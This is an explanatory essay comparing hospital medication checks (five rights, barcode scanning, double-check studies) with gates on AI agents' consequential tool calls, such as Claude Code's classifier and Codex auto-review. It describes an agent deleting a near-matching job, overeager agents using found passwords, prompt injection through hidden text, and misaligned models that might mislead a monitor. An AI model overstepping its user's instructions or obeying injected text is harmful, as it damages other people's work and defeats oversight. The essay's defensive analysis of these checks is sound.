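# Should AI agents verify instructions before consequential tool calls? The evidence from medication safety

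## How hospitals check a dose, and how an agent's action can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a command or use a service. Some calls only read information, such as a list of files or a web page. Others change something outside the model, such as a database, a bank balance or a colleague's inbox. A call is consequential if its effect is costly, reaches other people or is hard to undo. Developers can put a gate in front of such calls, which is a check that runs first and can allow the call, block it or refer it to a person. They then have to decide which calls need a gate, what to compare each call with, and who or what does the comparing.

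Hospitals have much longer experience than AI developers in deciding when to verify an instruction. A nurse who injects a patient is acting on someone else's instruction and usually cannot remove the drug afterwards. Prescribers, pharmacists and nurses therefore check a dose at several points before it is given, and researchers have spent decades counting the errors that reach patients despite these checks. Most equivalent counts for AI agents date from 2025 and 2026.

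### From the prescription to the bedside

Heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is a useful example because hospitals count it among their riskiest drugs. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on the US government patient-safety website PSNet, explains that heparin is risky because staff must calculate the dose from the patient's weight and test the blood often. Too much heparin causes bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of clots. The primer divides the drug's path to the patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration.

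The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, publishes the guidance its inspectors apply to hospitals. Under CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), only the practitioner responsible for the patient, or another practitioner whom state law and hospital policy allow to prescribe, may order a drug. The order must give the patient, the drug, the dose, the frequency, the route into the body, the date and time, and the prescriber's name. For a drug like heparin, it must also give the patient's weight, which each hospital must record in one standard way because mixing pounds and kilograms can cause conversion errors. CMS also expects hospitals to prohibit orders to "resume previous orders", because the reader has to work out what those orders were.

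The order then has to reach the pharmacy intact. In a paper system, a clerk reads the handwriting and copies it. If the doctor gives the order aloud, the nurse should repeat it back before sending it on, according to MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients. Electronic ordering has reduced copying errors but not eliminated them.

The pharmacist judges whether the order is a good one. CMS expects a pharmacist to review every order before the pharmacy releases the first dose, except in an emergency. The pharmacist checks whether the treatment suits the patient, whether it duplicates a drug the patient already takes, whether the dose, frequency and route are appropriate, and whether an allergy, another drug, food or a second illness makes it dangerous. A pharmacist who doubts the heparin dose asks the prescriber about it, and the hospital keeps a written record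 of the outcome. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) did not change the guidance on pharmacist review or on giving drugs.

The last check belongs to the nurse, who confirms the "five rights" before each dose. CMS defines them roughly like this:

- Right patient: the wristband, identity card or patient's own answer agrees with the medication record and the drug's label.
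- Right medication: the drug is the one on the order, and the patient has no documented allergy to it.
- Right dose: the amount is the amount on the order, and the order itself is not dangerously high or low.
- Right route: the way in (by mouth, into a muscle, into a vein) suits this drug and this patient.
- Right time: the dose keeps to the schedule on the order.

Many hospitals automate part of this check with barcode medication administration (BCMA), in which the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer compares both with the order. *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) reports that BCMA reduces errors when staff use it as intended. Hospitals particularly want help at this stage because there is usually nobody after the nurse to catch a mistake. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues,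 2008) notes that mistakes made here are the least likely to be intercepted.

*The Five "Rights"* (1999), a newsletter article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes the five rights as goals that come with little guidance on how to reach them. A nurse in a home where residents wear no name bracelets still has to identify the right patient, and asking aloud has led to errors when someone misheard a name or a patient was confused. CMS adds that errors can happen even when staff follow all five rights, for example because the prescription was wrong. That doesn't quite fit its own definition of the right dose, which makes the nurse responsible for noticing an unsafe order. In practice, the nurse backs up the pharmacist in catching unsafe orders, with less time and less information about drugs.

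### From the user's words to the tool call

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's counterpart to the heparin dose. The example is adapted from an internal log of incidents with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands for programmers. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running or waiting to run on a shared cluster of computers. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

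The incident involved two tool calls. The first fetched information about the jobs and returned it to the model as text. The model then chose one job and wrote the second call, to delete it. Nothing outside the model changes until the second call runs, so a check that can block the call before then can still prevent all of the harm.

The user's request leaves out almost everything a heparin order contains. It has a verb and the word "my", and the agent guessed the target. Ward checks work partly because the order has compulsory fields to check against. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on checking agents' plans, identifies turning a plain-language request into an exact specification as the bottleneck. Someone has to do this before software can check a sequence of actions, whether the check happens before, during or after the actions run.

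The agent itself could have checked the deletion by noticing that the name was only a near match and asking about it. It was well placed to do so because it had just read the cluster's response, but the same model that made the guess would have been reviewing it. Some products also discourage such questions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation for Claude Code, auto mode (in which the agent works without routine approvals) encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions.

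A second possibility is to use fixed program rules, such as a list of commands that may always run, a list of commands that may never run, or a cluster rule that stops one user from deleting another's job. These rules are fast and give the same answer every time. They can determine who owns a job, but not which job the user meant.

A second model can at least check an action against the user's words. In Claude Code, a separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, does this for each pending command. OpenAI has built something similar for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent now rules on requests to act outside the sandbox, which previously went to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*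 documentation, after a refusal Codex has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask.

The user is the only checker who knows which job "my job" meant, but people approve nearly every request an agent puts in front of them.

Products run these checkers in sequence, starting with those that take the least computation. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, then lets through most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, then sends what remains to the classifier. If the classifier blocks repeatedly, Claude Code returns the decision to the person. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, uses a similar order. Giri and Raina (2026) explain in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* that a model reviews whatever the user's rules do not cover, and approves it, blocks it or asks the user when unsure. Review by a model is now ordinary practice. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto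 mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a model would review actions by default on its main subscription plans.

### Authority, match and instruction

A checker also needs to know what it is checking for. An authority check tests whether someone entitled to request the action did so. On the ward, the rules on who may write an order serve this purpose. A match check tests whether the action is the one the instruction describes, which is what the scanner and most of the five rights do. An instruction check tests whether the instruction itself is clear and sensible, and the pharmacist's review covers this.

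Each can fail while the other two pass. The cases below are invented, and the job cases vary the real incident.

| What fails | Heparin on the ward | "Cancel my job" |
|---|---|---|
| Authority only | The dose is sensible and the nurse gives exactly what the order describes, but its writer has no right to prescribe. | The user names a job precisely and for good reason. The agent deletes that job, which belongs to a colleague. |
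| Match only | A doctor writes a correct order. The nurse picks up a similar-looking vial of a different strength. | The user has two jobs and says which one to cancel. The agent deletes the other. |
| Instruction only | A doctor enters a weight of 176 pounds as 176 kilograms. The nurse gives exactly the dose on the order. | The user has one job, and the agent deletes it. The user had forgotten that a colleague was waiting for its results. |

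In the pounds-and-kilograms case, the patient actually weighs about 80 kilograms and receives 2.2 times the proper dose. The wristband, the vial and the order all agree, so a scanner that only compares them with one another won't detect the error. To catch it, someone has to look at the order and notice that it is strange.

The real incident differs from every row of the table because all three checks are in doubt at once. Anthropic gives two grounds for blocking the deletion: the job may not have been the one the user intended, which is a match problem, and it could have belonged to someone else, which is an authority problem. The instruction was too vague to settle either. Anthropic's classifier largely combines match and authority into one test of whether the user's words cover the particular action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says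 otherwise. Under the more specific rules in the current documentation, Claude may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but by default the classifier blocks the deletion of other people's or pre-existing resources that the user has not named.

The information available to the checker also matters. Before the classifier reviews a call, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent can argue persuasively for a false claim, such as that a target is definitely its own. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, since those may contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job's identifier on the cluster or made it up. A pharmacist reviewing an order has far more of the relevant information.

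Authority is also harder to trace among agents than on a ward. A heparin order still has the prescriber's name on it at the bedside. But when one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction instead of the user's message, so every task will appear fully authorised to a checker that monitors only the second agent. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handover, when the original request is still available.

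### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons, and they resemble what goes wrong on a ward to very different degrees.

Agent errors most closely resemble medication errors when the agent makes an honest mistake about how far an action will reach, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch of the code for its own. Nurses and pharmacists similarly confuse drugs whose names or packages look alike, which is why some labels print the differing letters in capitals. ISMP attributes part of the problem to confirmation bias. People who pick up the wrong product often say afterwards that they read the label, and they may well have read it carefully but seen the name they expected. An agent's choice of the nearest job name looks very similar from the outside, though nothing in the incident shows that the cause inside the model is the same.

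Overeager behaviour is Anthropic's term for an agent that understands the goal, tries to help and goes further than the user would approve. It might use a password it found, or delete something that seemed to be in the way. A nurse who gave a helpful extra drug without an order would be doing the same, and hospitals forbid this by requiring an order for every drug. Hospital staff also have a long history of improvising around checks to get their work done. The "Cancel my job" case involves some overeagerness, because the agent took the initiative in choosing a target, but the agent may also have believed that the job was the user's.

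In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads while working, and those instructions redirect the agent to the attacker's purpose. The closest hospital equivalent is a forged prescription, but the similarity is weak. A nurse who found a note in a box of heparin telling her to give it to someone else would not mistake it for an order, whereas a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text.

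The fourth reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tested every model for it. Some hospital staff steal drugs, and CMS requires hospitals to account for the receipt and disposal of controlled substances. This stock count is separate from the checks on a dose. The five rights and the pharmacist's review rest on the assumption that everyone involved wants the patient to get the right drug.

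Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, whatever the cause, which makes sense for a gate that examines only the action. But the cause affects who can be trusted to check. An agent may catch its own honest mistake on a second look, but it cannot be relied on to report that it is following an attacker's text or a goal of its own. Clinical evidence about well-meaning colleagues is therefore a poor guide to those last two cases.

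### Where the two settings differ

The most obvious difference is time. A second nurse has to leave another patient to check a dose, whereas a second model typically adds a few seconds for a round trip to a server. Anthropic also found that its classifier blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate through long sessions, while people's rate fell. A developer can therefore check far more actions than a ward can, at least when a machine does the checking.

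A nurse, however, can refuse an order. CMS tells hospitals to strongly encourage staff to raise doubts about an order with the prescriber, and to resolve those doubts promptly. The person who carries out the instruction therefore also checks the instruction itself, which a scanner does not do. An agent can also decline or ask, but its developers decide how readily it does so, and users who want long tasks finished overnight have reason to prefer one that seldom stops.

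A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse have different training and look at different records, so each has a fair chance of noticing an error that another makes. Two copies of the same model have the same training, so if one reads "my job" as the job with the nearest name, the other may accept that reading. Claude Code normally sends its own review requests to a fixed model, Claude Sonnet 5, whatever model is doing the work. When Sonnet 5 is unavailable, most sessions fall back to the model already running the session.

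## Choosing which actions need a check

Checking every action is rarely worthwhile, because checks take time and occasionally stop an action that was fine. A designer therefore has to estimate, for each kind of action, whether the benefits of a check would outweigh these drawbacks.

### When a check pays for itself

A check pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

where

- p is the chance that an action of this kind is wrong
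- d is the share of wrong actions that the check catches
- L is the loss when a wrong action goes ahead
- c is the cost of running the check once, including any delay
- f is the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that the check stops
- B is the cost of one wrongful stop.

The left side is the expected saving from a check. An action is wrong with probability p, the check catches a wrong action with probability d, and each catch prevents a loss of L. The right side is the expected loss from checking. Every check adds a loss of c, whether the action is right or wrong. The check also stops a share f of the harmless actions, which make up 1 − p of the total, and each of those stops adds a loss of B.

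Here is an example with invented stakes. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is wrong, and a wrong call costs either $20,000 (lost customer data) or $50 (a small file that must be rewritten). Asking the user to approve a call takes 15 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, so c is $0.25. We assume that nobody refuses a harmless call. An automated check by a second model costs $0.01 and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, the rate in Anthropic's internal traffic. Each wrongful block wastes five minutes of the same person's time, or $5. In an experiment that Anthropic ran, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%.

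| Per 1,000 calls | Human prompt | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the check | $250 | $10 |
| Cost of wrongful blocks | $0 | $20 |
| Saving if a wrong call loses $20,000 | $2,720 | $17,800 |
| Net gain at $20,000 | $2,470 | $17,770 |
| Saving if a wrong call loses $50 | $6.80 | $44.50 |
| Net gain at $50 | −$243 | $14.50 |

The prompt breaks even when the potential loss is about $1,840, and the automated check when it is about $34. Both are therefore worth running when $20,000 is at stake. At $50, the prompt costs far more than it saves, and the automated check is barely worth running.

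These thresholds change a lot with the inputs. If a wrongful block leaves an overnight task idle until morning, and B is $50 instead of $5, the automated check needs a loss of about $236 to break even. p is the hardest input to know because a developer has to estimate it from past incidents, some of which go unnoticed. If only one call in 10,000 is wrong, the automated check is still easily worth running for a $20,000 loss, the prompt is barely worth running ($272 against $250), and neither is worth running for a $50 loss.

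### A ward that dropped its double checks

The paediatric intensive care unit at Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, used to require a second nurse to check every dose of certain high-risk drugs. When a nurse scanned one of these drugs, the computer locked on that screen until a colleague signed. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, report that finding a colleague took 2 to 32 minutes, 7.5 on average. Over five years the hospital had run at least four projects to get staff to follow the procedure, with no appreciable change in errors. After another error in the unit in summer 2019, the team began to question whether the check was worth having. The unit then switched to a single nurse, who could still call a colleague with questions.

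Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, compared the two periods using 40 months of data on 4,417 children and 37,968 doses of the drugs concerned. Reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94. The share of nurses who favoured single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

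Reported errors were very rare. The 2024 paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08%. If this is the share of doses with a reported error, the whole study contained between 8 and 30 errors. If there were ten in each period, from equal numbers of doses, the true error rate could have more than doubled or more than halved after the change without the difference reaching statistical significance. The team's 2021 article reported a fall from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year, but no significant fall appeared over the full 40 months. The 2021 percentages are so much higher that the two publications probably calculated their rates from different totals.

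A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the change from that of anything else that happened at the same time. The unit taught its staff about the evidence on double checks and how people behave when they share a task, which may have made them more careful. A unit that acts just after a bad error may also look better later only because bad runs end. The measure could be biased in favour of single checks, since it counts only the errors that staff report. Without a second nurse who might notice and report a mistake, reports could fall even if errors rise. The unit also kept its existing procedures for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, and the pilot left out cardiac patients.

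The study shows that one unit stopped requiring second checks and saved a great deal of time, with no obvious disaster. It doesn't show that single checks are as safe as double checks, let alone that they would be safe in a hospital without the same equipment. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), a commentary on the study, suggests that computers were probably calculating the doses and that barcode scanning already covered much of what a second nurse would check.

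So where other checks already run, d in the rule should count only the errors they miss, which changes the agent example considerably. If the automated check runs first and catches 89% of wrong calls, the remaining expected loss at the $20,000 stake is $2,200 per 1,000 calls. Adding a human prompt costs about $250 for the same 1,000 calls, so it pays only if people catch more than 11% of the errors the automated check missed. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That can make sense if the reviewer looks hard at one important change, but much less so if the change is one more prompt in a long series.

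### A trial of single checks in England

British researchers are preparing the kind of trial that could answer the question better. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a £2.29 million research programme on replacing routine double checks in hospitals, according to NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study*. The study's entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2026) puts the cost of these checks to the National Health Service (NHS) at between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year.

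The current stage, which began in September 2026, covers six hospital services in three NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each service removes the second signature from its electronic system and makes a single check the default. New and temporary staff can have a "supported" check, in which they prepare the drug alone and ask a colleague about one specific difficulty, such as a calculation. The study excludes cancer wards. Before and after the change, research nurses watch staff give doses and compare what they see with the patient's chart, so the study doesn't rely on staff to report their own mistakes.

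This stage is meant to find out whether a large randomised trial is practical and to choose a non-inferiority margin for it. It won't settle whether single checks are safe, because it has no control group, will cover between 360 and 1,080 observed doses, and will not include a statistical test of the difference. The margin is the largest increase in errors that people would accept in return for quicker treatment and more nursing time. Five or six clinicians will discuss where to set it in one workshop, and about as many patients and members of the public will do so in another. In effect, they will be choosing a value for p·d·L, and they will have to do it openly. Developers who stop asking users to approve each action also accept more errors to save time, usually without stating how many.

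### The case for checking a short list

ISMP, the safety organisation that criticised the five rights, wants hospitals to keep some double checks. It maintains a list of high-alert drugs, which began with six in 1989. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines them as drugs with a heightened risk of serious harm when someone uses them in error. Mistakes with them may be no more common than with other drugs. A drug therefore gets on the list because of the harm an error could cause (L), even if the probability of an error (p) is ordinary.

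Even so, ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) recommends a check by a second nurse only for a few tasks, drugs and patients, rather than for every drug on the list, because staff without enough time will check badly. A hospital should first decide what error it hopes to catch. For a wrong drug, dose or patient, ISMP considers a barcode scanner more reliable than a second nurse. For a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mixed-up line, a second nurse may be the best option. ISMP also describes a cancer service where the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate or confirm the patient's body surface area, but nobody confirms that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle. That service could gain much more from checking the day than from checking the body surface area again.

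ISMP's strongest argument concerns rare disasters. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* responds to researchers who doubted the value of double checks, partly because few medication errors harm anyone. ISMP agrees that this is true of drugs in general but argues that the most dangerous drugs are different. It adds that only two of the 13 studies in the researchers' review looked at checks limited to those drugs.

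Suppose, again with invented prices, that the second nurse adds eight minutes at $1 a minute and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Under the rule, the check is worth doing if it prevents at least one death in every 1.25 million doses. The Michigan study of 37,968 doses could not have detected an effect that small, so its result doesn't refute ISMP. But the check could also cause deaths if it delays an antibiotic or takes the second nurse away from a patient who is getting worse, and nobody has measured well whether it prevents more deaths than it causes.

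Hospitals' actual lists are much longer than ISMP intends. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All of them required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, where the second person also helps to prevent theft. 78% required them for all children's medicines, 77% for intravenous drugs and 38% for intravenous fluids. Many required them for "complex" calculations without defining the word. Halligan and colleagues suggest that lists grow after local accidents, so an error with a bag of fluid permanently adds fluids to the list. A developer who adds a check after each incident and never removes one will end up with a similarly long list.

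Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, would drop mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when a second check is warranted. Some support comes from an Australian study of children's wards, for which Partnership Centre for Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* reports 29 errors per 100 doses with an optional double check and 37 without. But the idea transfers badly to agents because it depends on the nurse knowing when she is unsure, and an agent that confidently picks the wrong job has no reason to request a check. A fixed list of actions that always get a check is safer for agents than leaving the choice to the model that is about to act.

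### How agent systems sort actions

Claude Code's sequence of checks amounts to such a list, with three tiers. The first holds tools that cannot change anything and actions the user has chosen to always allow. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the check.

Edits inside the project folder form the second tier. They skip the classifier because programmers can examine the changes later and normally keep a project under version control, which records earlier versions of the files. The classifier reviews the third tier, which includes shell commands, web requests, outside services, files elsewhere on the computer and the launch of more agents. In Anthropic's manual mode, the user has to approve most edits too.

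In terms of the rule, the first two tiers assume that L is close to zero. That is mostly reasonable, but a user may object to an agent reading a password file even though this changes nothing. An edit inside the project can also do damage later if it changes a script that another program will run. The third tier includes both harmless and destructive actions, since a shell command can list a folder or erase a disk. Anthropic accepts this because an automated check uses few enough resources to run on many harmless commands. The tier would be far too broad if a person did the checking.

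Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a stricter rule for agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. Every irreversible call goes to a person unless somebody has verified the skill behind it. Metere defines four levels:

- Unverified: a person must approve every irreversible call.
- Declared: someone the operator trusts has examined the skill and vouches for a list of things it may do, such as paying money or posting to a channel. Irreversible calls on that list no longer need a person's approval.
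- Tested: the skill has also passed trials against simulated attacks, and the software keeps comparing its effects with the log of approved actions.
- Formal: a machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its list. Metere describes this level as aspirational.

The verification happens before the session starts, and the agent can't raise its own level. Metere's reason for having levels is that people who must approve every irreversible call soon start approving calls without reading them.

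Metere has not measured how well this proposal works, and it has two problems. First, a verified list covers kinds of action, but many agent errors concern the particular case. A skill with permission to cancel jobs can still cancel the wrong one. Second, the proposal treats all irreversible calls from an unverified skill alike, although L depends on more than whether an action can be undone. A $50 payment that nobody can recover would get a prompt, even though at one error in 1,000 the prompt costs about 37 times what it saves.

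Whether an action can be reversed still matters a lot. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, giving 0 to a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company.

### Actions that only look reversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if some second action exists such that doing both leaves the world exactly as it was. Few consequential actions meet this strict definition. Suppose an agent told to "cancel my job" cancels the wrong one. The job's owner can resubmit it, but it loses its place in the queue and any progress the program hadn't saved. Anthropic describes a near miss on a much larger scale, in which Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

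*POLAR* (2026) therefore scores reversibility by degrees. An action that another action can fully reverse gets a weight w. An action that can only be compensated for scores w·(1 − loss), where the loss is the part that can't be recovered, such as a cancellation fee. An action that can be undone only within a limit, such as before a refund period ends, scores w inside the limit and 0 outside it. Effects on the outside world score 0.

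In medicine, many actions can't be undone but can be counteracted if someone notices the error in time. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The scanner confirmed the match with the order, and the nurse gave the dose. She then had second thoughts, tested the patient's blood sugar and gave glucose to counteract the insulin.

Some actions can be undone only on the agent's side. For example, an agent can delete a message it posted, but people may already have read it. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, calls such actions "agent-reversible" and places them between reversible and irreversible. L3M classifies each tool by its least reversible effect. The tool's maker may declare it harder to undo than that, but the system won't start if the maker declares it easier to undo.

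Makers' own labels do seem to need this kind of control. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the makers' labels implied a different class. Waghmare and Sufi's classes are also open to dispute, since only 75 of the 148 ratings approved by an AI-assisted reviewer matched theirs. The classes were still useful in recorded agent sessions, where a gate based on them stopped the relevant action in all 29 successful attacks. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes stopped it in 18. The gate made nine more requests for approval across 1,209 harmless sessions.

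Waghmare and Sufi also tried to recover from changes to files, databases and web pages, and found that success depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. A backup helps only if it was made before the mistake, and restoring it can erase a colleague's later work. The same command may therefore be reversible at one time but not at another. Anthropic now accounts for one such case in Claude Code by showing the classifier, before a command that could discard work not yet recorded in version control, whether any such work exists.

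It can be impossible to tell what a command will do from its wording. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers run to delete files that the computer can easily rebuild. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the files that can be rebuilt, and in another it removes the source code and its recorded history. A check that reads only the command cannot distinguish between these cases.

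Their system, Caper, checks a command after running it in an isolated copy of the workspace. It takes a snapshot of the copy, runs the command, and gives a second model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and whether it tried to reach the network. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why; otherwise the changes stay. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a harmful tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues designed those tasks, but Caper also did best on a benchmark by other researchers, with harm in 6.7% of tasks against at least 14.8% for the other systems.

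Caper makes mistakes less harmful as well as easier to catch, because a blocked command leaves no changes behind. This works only for effects that stay inside the snapshot, so Wu and colleagues turn off the network. Caper can then report that a command tried to send a file, but it cannot do a trial run of a task whose purpose is to send one.

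## Checking that the action matches the instruction

The cheapest way to check an action is often to have a program compare it with a record of what someone asked for. Hospitals do this with barcode scanners. Helmons, Wargel and Daniels (2009), in *Effect of bar-code-assisted medication administration on medication administration errors and accuracy*, report that 5% of US hospitals with 300 to 399 beds used them in 2002. In a 2014 survey of 325 US hospitals, almost 94% did (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2021, *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety*).

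### What happens when a nurse scans a dose

Helmons and colleagues studied a teaching hospital in southern California, where the procedure worked like this:

1. A doctor orders a drug on a computer. The order goes to the pharmacy's system and on to the patient's electronic medication administration record, which lists the drugs the patient should receive and when.
2. When a dose falls due, it appears on the nurse's work list. The nurse takes the drug from a cabinet on the ward.
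3. At the bedside, the nurse opens the patient's record and scans the barcode on the wristband.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on each package. The computer compares the drug, its form (such as tablet or injection), the dose and the time with the record.

The computer warns the nurse when a scan doesn't match the order, for example because the wristband belongs to another patient or the nurse has come several hours early. Suppose the nurse picks up a similar-looking vial of heparin in the wrong strength. The vial's barcode identifies the strength, the computer finds no order for it, and the nurse gets the warning while the drug is still in the vial. If everything matches, most systems log the dose as given, as Shah, Lo and colleagues (2016) explain in *Bar Code Medication Administration Technology*, a review of studies on scanning.

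Comparing codes by computer is a match check because it doesn't test whether the order itself is correct. It has an advantage over a nurse reading the label, since a computer has no confirmation bias.

The nurse also didn't write the record. In a paper system, the nurse checks the drug against a hand-copied chart, which may contain copying mistakes. Before the Californian hospital had scanners, it printed each chart once a day, and staff had to copy any later changes onto the printout.

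Scanning also makes staff more likely to check at all. Shah and colleagues describe a surgical ward in London where staff gave 82.6% of doses without checking the patient's identity. After the hospital introduced electronic ordering, automated cabinets and scanning together, that share fell to 18.9%.

### The study at Brigham and Women's Hospital

The best-known evidence comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010), which compared 35 adult medical, surgical and intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston before and after they began scanning bar codes. Two to four units started every two weeks. Nurse observers watched staff give drugs two to four weeks before each unit started and again four to eight weeks afterwards. They observed 14,041 administrations, and the researchers also reviewed 3,082 transcriptions of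 orders.

The hospital already had electronic ordering and automated drug cabinets. The new system added scanners and an electronic administration record, which replaced the handwritten chart. The table's breakdown by error type comes from Shah and colleagues.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All errors except timing | 11.5% (776 of 6,723) | 6.8% (495 of 7,318) |
| Wrong drug | 1.0% | 0.4% |
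| Wrong dose | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Wrong route | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Errors in documenting the dose | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Potential adverse drug events, except from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Doses more than an hour early or late | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Transcription errors | 6.1% (110 of 1,799) | 0 |

Errors other than timing errors fell by 41%, a difference far too large to be due to chance, but the new system may not have caused all of it. The observers could see whether a nurse was using a scanner, and no control group of wards stayed on paper throughout the study. Shah and colleagues gave this study, like the other four in their review, zero out of two points for comparability between groups. The staggered start makes other explanations slightly less likely, because a single event elsewhere in the hospital would have come at different stages of the rollout for different units.

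Two clinicians judged whether each error was a potential adverse drug event, meaning that it could have hurt the patient. The fall from 3.1% to 1.6% therefore means 1.5 fewer potentially harmful errors per 100 doses. The reduction in injuries would be much smaller, because many patients who get a potentially harmful dose come to no harm. The number of potentially life-threatening errors did not fall significantly, though such errors are rare enough that even a study of this size could miss a real improvement. On the London ward, errors also became less common, but their average severity did not change significantly.

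If scanning accounts for the whole change, the Boston figures suggest that d (the share of errors caught) in the previous section's rule is roughly 0.6 for wrong drugs and 0.4 for wrong doses. These values reflect how nurses actually use scanners, including doses that nobody scanned, so d might be higher if nurses scanned every dose.

### How much of the benefit comes from scanning

Scanning needs an electronic record, so hospitals usually introduce the two together. Some of the Boston results clearly come from the record. Transcription errors disappeared because nobody had to transcribe orders any more, and scanning a wristband doesn't affect how an order gets onto a chart.

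Documentation errors fell by 2.3 percentage points, about half of the total fall of 4.7 points, most likely because the system logs each dose automatically. The scan starts this logging, but comparing the drug with the order contributes little to it. Wrong drugs, doses and routes, the errors that a match check should catch, together fell by 1.7 points, a little over a third of the total. This benefit is much smaller than the total fall, but it is still large because these errors give someone the wrong substance or amount.

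Helmons and colleagues found something similar in California. Excluding timing errors, the error rate on medical and surgical wards fell by 58% from a baseline of 8.0%. Much of the improvement came from fewer forgotten doses and fewer drugs that were unavailable when the patient needed them. A scanner can't detect a forgotten dose, because there is no package to scan, so the on-screen work list is a more plausible cause of that improvement.

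Other research suggests that electronic systems without scanning prevent many errors. *Impact of interventions designed to reduce medication administration errors in hospitals*, a 2014 review of 13 controlled studies, reports 29% fewer errors than in the comparison group for scanning with an electronic record (risk ratio 0.71) and 49% fewer for electronic ordering (risk ratio 0.51). The results come from different hospitals, so they don't show that ordering systems work better than scanners.

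*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) summarises an Australian study with control wards, in which an electronic medication system prevented 4.2 errors per 100 doses, of which 3.4 were timing errors. Serious errors fell by 56%. The paper doesn't mention whether the system included scanning, so the study is only weak evidence about the effect of an electronic record without scanning.

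To settle the question, researchers would need to give some wards the electronic record and other wards the same record with scanners. Neither the Boston nor the Californian study made this comparison. A hospital gains a lot from having one current version of each order that everyone works from, so a developer who adds a match check without first creating such a record may see less benefit than the Boston study reported.

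### Later reviews and other hospitals

The results also vary between wards. In the Californian hospital's intensive care units, errors other than timing did not change significantly, going from 11.0% to 9.9%. Forgotten doses were already uncommon there, so the work list had fewer to prevent. Scanning also had drawbacks on the ordinary wards, where nurses were distracted or interrupted during 25.2% of doses, up from 15.5%, and more often gave a drug without explaining it to the patient.

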